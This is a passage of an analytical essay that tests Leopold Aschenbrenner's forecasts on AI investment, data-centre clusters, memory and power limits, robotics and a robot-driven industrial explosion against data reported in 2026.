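Spending $1 trillion a year, which Aschenbrenner expected by 2027, would be about 3% of American national income. As a precedent he cites British railway investment in the 1840s, which added up to about 40% of a year's national income. For the United States today that would be $11 trillion over a decade. He also notes that the American government borrowed more than 60% of national income in the Second World War. These precedents show that a society can divert that much, but AI investment has to earn its money back sooner than railway investment did. Track lasts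 for decades, whereas Patel and Dean reckon that the chips, some 70% of the cost, are worthless after three years.

So the argument depends heavily on the revenue forecast. OpenAI's annualized revenue had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in six months. Aschenbrenner extended that trend and concluded that a company such as Google or Microsoft would earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. To make this figure seem more plausible, he imagined a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million subscribers paying $100 a month for an AI add-on, which would bring in $140 billion a year.

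Google and Microsoft probably haven't reached $100 billion a year in AI revenue. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found Google still short of that in May 2026. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, took in $33.2 billion in the September quarter, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). That is $133 billion a year, but it covers all cloud computing, and AI would have to make up three-quarters of it to reach $100 billion.

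*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect for 2026 at $720–740 billion. Even if a third of that had nothing to do with AI, these four companies alone would almost reach the $500 billion that Aschenbrenner predicted for the whole world. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027, which would match Aschenbrenner's other forecast.

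The four companies can't keep funding this spending from their profits. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Reaching $2 trillion in 2028 will require heavy borrowing or much more revenue.

晓静 reports that in the 2026 letter Aschenbrenner expects the leading AI laboratories' combined annualised revenue to exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027. By his account, professional investors expect $120–200 billion from Anthropic, the laboratory he favours most. He says it would take only 50,000 customers each spending $20 million a year on Claude to reach $1 trillion, and that his own fund already spends about $20 million. But a fund run by someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 is not a typical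 customer, and the calculation is no reason to expect 50,000 customers spending that much within a year.

### The clusters of 2026 and 2028

Aschenbrenner's predictions for 2026 in the first table have proved almost exactly right. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest operating site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW in November, compared with the 1 GW he predicted. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that Epoch estimates the cost at $35 billion, and he had predicted tens of billions. The largest site Epoch had observed by May held 760,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch projected that three sites would reach a million by November. The record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year, compared with 3.2-fold in his trend.

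The worldwide totals are harder to check. Epoch estimated in *Largest AI Data Center* that manufacturers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so sales of tens of millions more in 2026 are likely. Aschenbrenner's electricity figure, 5% of American generation, may prove too high. It equals a steady 24 GW, while The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's AI chips at just over 10 GW in January.

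Aschenbrenner forecasts a single cluster in 2028 with 10 million H100-equivalents and 10 GW of power. Microsoft's Wisconsin site, the largest under construction, should reach about 2.3 GW that year. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that another site will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028, using about 1.75 GW. On these projections, his chip forecast is within a factor of two and his power forecast is more than four times too high.

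The gap comes mostly from better chips. The New Mexico site would use about 340 watts per H100-equivalent, or up to 480 with cooling, against the 1,000 that Aschenbrenner assumed. At that rate, 100 million H100-equivalents would need less than 50 GW. Aschenbrenner anticipated this case and thought companies would use the same power to get more computing. Current plans for 2028 don't match that expectation, but there is still time to start another site, because the largest ones go from empty land to operation in under two years.

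At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, the Wisconsin site would cost about $70 billion. That is well short of the hundreds of billions in Aschenbrenner's table for 2028, but not far from the $100 billion cluster he thinks is enough for AGI.

### Is power or memory scarcer now?

In late 2026 memory looks like the tighter limit, and AI companies are outbidding the makers of consumer electronics for it. In a forecast that Android Authority reported in December, the market researcher IDC found that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost 29% more in 2026 than in 2025, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14%.

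They can outbid other users of electricity even more easily. According to the 2026 letter, as 晓静 describes it, a kilowatt-hour's worth of computing used to bring in $1–2 and now brings in $5–10 when the chips run AI agents. The electricity usually costs around ten cents. A company can therefore pay several times the normal price for power from its own generators and still make money, which helps explain why the gigawatt sites opened roughly on schedule despite the wait for turbines. Memory has no substitute available on that scale, even at a high price, although the letter suggests some companies will switch to flash storage for part of the work.

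The evidence is mixed. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Power could easily become the tighter limit again by 2028, when companies will want several gigawatts at a time and turbine makers will still be filling old orders.

Taking supplies from other industries also works only for a while. Once AI has gone from using half of the world's memory to using all of it, its supply can grow only as fast as manufacturers build factories. Aschenbrenner's own table has the same shift for TSMC, with AI using a quarter of 2024 capacity in 2026, all of it in 2028 and four times as much in 2030. His forecasts have done well while companies could still buy capacity that others were using, so that record is weak evidence for his 2028 and 2030 figures.

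### A large cluster is not a large training run

Aschenbrenner treats the size of the largest cluster as a guide to how much computing goes into the best model, but it is no longer a reliable one. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so growth of 0.5 OOM a year would put the largest run of 2026 at about 2 × 10^27. The largest run in the Epoch data that *Power & grid demand* reproduces is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-5 took only about 6 × 10^25. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates for them had typically been too high.

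A million H100s working at 40% of their maximum speed would perform 10^26 operations in about three days. A company with a gigawatt site therefore uses most of its capacity for other things, such as serving customers and running experiments. Epoch AI notes that a single site can run many jobs at once.

This makes premise 4 less demanding than Aschenbrenner suggested. If models keep improving this fast on training runs of about 10^26 operations, a delay to the trillion-dollar cluster would not necessarily delay AGI. The delay would matter more after AGI, when automated researchers add to the demand for chips. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability, but he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

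## Would superintelligence quickly solve robotics and multiply industry?

Premise 5 is that superintelligence solves robotics and sets off an industrial explosion, which extends the argument to physical work. Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that he used to share the common view that slow progress in robotics would hold AI back, and he explains why he changed his mind.

Aschenbrenner thinks engineers have nearly solved the hardware, and that robots mainly lack a good way to learn. Language models could learn from the whole internet, but there is no dataset of that size for robot movements. Researchers have to work around this, for example by taking a model already trained on images and text and training it further in simulation. If people don't find the right method before AGI arrives, he expects automated researchers to find it. AI would then replace human managers in factories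 and direct the human workers, and soon robots would do everything.

Full automation matters because a company that keeps adding factories today runs out of people to staff them, whereas robot factories could also make their own workers. Aschenbrenner expects economic growth of 30% a year or more, and quite possibly several doublings a year. He cites as precedent Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 860 years under farming, every 58 years in the age of science and commerce, and every 15 years under industry. A fall in the doubling time from 15 years to one would be proportionally about as large as the fall from 860 to 58.

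Aschenbrenner concedes that robots couldn't start building factories right away. He allows a few years to solve the learning problem, make the first robots, and test robots in the physical world, which is slower than testing in simulation. He also expects regulation and public resistance to slow things down, but doesn't estimate by how much.

Aschenbrenner argues that robots will be able to do the work, that companies can mass-produce them, and that robots will then build their own factories. Each claim needs its own evidence, because robots that can do any job might still be scarce for years.

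### Can robots do the work?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, defends the view that robots mainly lack control. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots. These machines already do skilled work when a skilled person controls them.

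The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, disagreed in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Many companies hope to teach robots with videos of people at work, but Brooks argued that videos leave out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and people with numbed fingertips struggle to light a match even when they can see their hands. Engineers knew how to record sound and pictures long before AI learned from them, but they have no comparable way to record touch. If Brooks is right, automated researchers would need new sensors and a lot of practice with real objects, as well as reasoning, to build a dexterous robot.

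Binder's essay contains a partial answer. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. The example is imperfect because the wearer feels some of the force through the cable. Robots have also done surprisingly delicate work without touch. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes a robot from the company Physical Intelligence that opened a lock with a key, apparently without force sensors. It took about five times as long as a person and had probably trained on that lock. Across a set of similarly difficult tasks, the company's robots succeeded about 52% of the time. Brooks seems too pessimistic about what is possible without touch, but these robots are far from reliable enough for a factory.

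Rivière and Denain surveyed robotics in February 2026. Robots were already delivering food and moving goods around warehouses commercially. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picked items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. Most other handling and assembly was still confined to the laboratory. A humanoid robot from Figure sorted packages for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95%, but at about a quarter of a worker's speed. In the attempt that came closest to assembling IKEA furniture, the robot held the planks in place while a person drove in all the screws.

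They identified transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places, as the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations showed a robot doing a task it had trained for in a familiar setting, but Physical Intelligence's models could fold laundry and tidy up in unfamiliar homes.

This evidence fits Aschenbrenner's diagnosis fairly well, since poor transfer is a failure of learning. Robotics also seems to be moving towards broad training, as language models did. The Toyota Research Institute compared a general model, adapted to each task, with models each trained for a single task. Across 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, the general model did as well or better on nearly every task.

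There is some direct evidence that AI can do robotics research too. Anthropic had teams of employees program a robot dog to find and fetch a beach ball, some with help from Claude and some without. In a later version of the experiment, Claude models could largely do the programming themselves. But the task required little dexterity, so it is better evidence that AI can write robot software than that it can solve the problem Brooks describes.

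Even slow robots can be an excellent investment. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically took 3 to 10 times as long as people, which would extend the payback period to 18 to 60 weeks. But the calculation applies only to jobs the robot can do, and there are few of those so far. Palihapitiya (2026), in *Physical AI*, cites Anthropic research that found robots are cheaper than people for just 0.3% of American working time.

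### How quickly could factories make them?

The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Output was doubling every six months, but mostly because people wanted robots for research or marketing. Live in the Future reports that the market leader, the Chinese company AgiBot, shipped 5,100 in 2025 and had reached 10,000 in total by March 2026.

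Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand soared. They concluded that manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They considered 5 to 10 million a year plausible and thought anything above 15 million would need unusual luck.

Much of the delay comes from building factories. A new one takes 6 to 9 months in China with unlimited money, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant takes 6 to 10 months. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Current world production would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of it went to humanoids.

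Suppliers could plausibly expand production of reducers 10- to 30-fold under such demand, because the parts need far less precision than computer chips. But Denain and Rivière assumed fairly simple hands. They estimate that designs like Tesla's current Optimus, which has about 50 actuators in each hand, could triple the number of reducers per robot. If Brooks is right about dexterity, good robots will therefore be harder to mass-produce as well as to design.

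Labour is a smaller constraint. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 workers in all. The estimates assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they don't count any help from the robots. Aschenbrenner's timeline of a few years is therefore reasonable for getting from a working robot to millions of them. Millions of robots would be a large new industry, but still a small part of the world's workforce.

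Announced capacity is a poor guide to progress. Palihapitiya reports that Elon Musk told investors in October 2026 that Tesla had begun early production on a line meant to make a million Optimus robots a year. The robot maker Agility has a plant with a target of 10,000 robots a year, but Denain and Rivière estimate its actual output at 150 to 500.

### How fast could robots multiply?

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, covers the later stages in more detail than Aschenbrenner does. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. This stage doesn't need robots, so it could begin while robotics still lags, but the limited supply of human workers means it can't continue indefinitely.

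In the next stage, robots run factories entirely. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with present physical technology such a system could double in about a year. They think nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things at a very small scale, could eventually cut this to days or weeks. This estimate is much weaker than the one-year estimate because it relies on comparisons with living cells and on extending manufacturing trends far beyond the data.

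If there were a million capable robots, their number would have to double ten times to reach a billion, because 2^10 is 1,024.

| Doubling time | Equivalent growth per year | Time from a million robots to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 years | 30% | 26 years |
| 2 years | 41% | 20 years |
| 1 year | 100% | 10 years |
| 6 months | 300% | 5 years |
| 3 months | 1,500% | 2.5 years |

If the first million robots exist by 2030, there would be a billion in 2040 at a doubling time of one year, or in mid-2032 at three months. Delaying the software breakthrough by two years would push either date back by two years, whereas the difference between the two doubling times moves the date by seven and a half years. The doubling time therefore matters more than the date of the breakthrough. Aschenbrenner's forecast is very loose on this point, since growth of 30% a year and two doublings a year both fit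 his description but give dates 21 years apart.

Binder derives the one-year figure most clearly. He takes the American government's 2017 tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, adds the equipment each industry needs, and assumes that machines do all the work. He then calculates the fastest the system could grow by reinvesting what it makes. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. A robot economy could put far more into growth. Binder finds that such an economy would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people took half the output for themselves, the economy would double every 20 months.

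This doubling time describes an economy that is already automated. Growth is slower in Binder's model of the transition, because the world starts with few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. The first doubling of total production takes several years. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again. So Aschenbrenner's "multiple doublings a year" can't describe the start of the explosion unless superintelligence finds much faster ways to make things. Binder doesn't rule that out, because he deliberately assumes no new technology.

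Experience would help. Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it, and for solar panels the cost has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total production. If a robot economy's doubling time fell at the same rate, starting from one year, ten doublings would take:

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ ≈ 4.5 years

The sum would never exceed five years however many doublings followed, so physical limits would have to end the process at some point. Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss natural resources as one such limit, along with the case for doubling times as short as a week, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

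Production also takes time that extra labour can't easily remove. If the economy doubles every three months, a factory that takes six months to build makes nothing until the economy has doubled twice. An advanced chip takes about three months to make before it can go into a robot. Doubling every year seems compatible with such delays, but doubling every three months would probably require different factories and a different way of making chips.

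### Would people and institutions hold it back?

The economists' objection about bottlenecks, which Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied to AI in 2017, matters more here because Aschenbrenner can no longer answer that only one small occupation is being automated. Binder replies that workers replaced by robots can move to the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

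That is a good answer, but it covers only a little over four of the ten doublings needed to go from a million robots to a billion. Binder expects engineers to automate the remaining tasks in the meantime. His answer also doesn't help when the slow step is something like a safety test that has to run for a year, because more workers can run more tests at once but can't make each test finish sooner.

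Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that inventing a technology is separate from adopting it, which depends on how quickly people and organisations change. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

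Binder thinks AI workers would spread faster than earlier machines, because hiring one would be more like hiring a skilled employee than rebuilding a factory. The comparison with electricity is also incomplete, because much of the delay in adopting electricity came from old factories, whereas an industrial explosion would consist mostly of new ones, which their owners could design for robots from the start. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for places full of people, such as hospitals and homes, but industrial growth doesn't depend much on robots there.

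Regulation could also slow new factories. Binder argues that stopping them everywhere would be very hard, because a state or country that banned them would lose the investment to other places. If production doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival. Aschenbrenner makes a similar point about military competition. This is a persuasive argument that somebody will eventually build robot factories, but it doesn't show that they will do so within the few years Aschenbrenner expects. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error, given that AGI might arrive in 2030 or in 2050, but it is a large error for an investor who forecasts superintelligence in 2028.

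### Robots in the 2026 letter

In the 2026 letter, Aschenbrenner hopes for a "ChatGPT moment" in robotics late in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026). Robots would start helping build data centres in 2028, and there would eventually be billions of them. Dina reports that the fund is betting on robots, so he also has a financial interest in this forecast.

A ChatGPT moment for robotics would not be enough to support the argument. ChatGPT made language models popular in 2022, but it could not replace most office workers. A robot with similarly broad but unreliable skills would attract a lot of investment but could not run a factory. Even that moment may come later than he hopes. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* describes robots that struggle to untangle cables or chop vegetables. OpenAI took nearly four years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT,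 so on that comparison robotics would have to advance faster than language models did to meet his timeline.

Robots seem unlikely to do much of the work on a data centre by 2028. Rivière and Denain found that construction was especially hard to automate because sites are disorderly and change every day, and that most construction robots did a single job, such as bricklaying or surveying. Connecting cables is also difficult. The battery maker CATL claimed 99% reliability for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs, but no robot had tried to connect all the cables inside an ordinary desktop computer.

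The letter's long-run price for robot labour is easier to believe. Faisal reports that Aschenbrenner thinks it could eventually fall to as little as $1 an hour. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs $1.14 an hour, before electricity and repairs. This assumes the robot works as fast as a person. At a fifth of that speed, an hour's worth of human work would cost $5.70, about what a Chinese factory worker earns. A billion of these robots would cost $30 trillion, roughly a year of American national income, so they would have to earn back their cost as their numbers grew.

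One objection to the letter is that AI laboratories own no assembly lines. A superintelligent model could design a better robot or chip in a day and still have to wait for another company to make it, and that company could demand much of the profit. This objection bears more on who profits than on whether the robots get built, because manufacturers will want the designs. Some companies are also trying to combine AI development with manufacturing and construction. Musk controls both an AI developer and Tesla's robot factory. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, plans to direct the company's robotics programme at building data centres. Altman calls data centres that replicate themselves "within grasp". They would still need chips, and a robot that can build a data centre can't necessarily build a chip factory.
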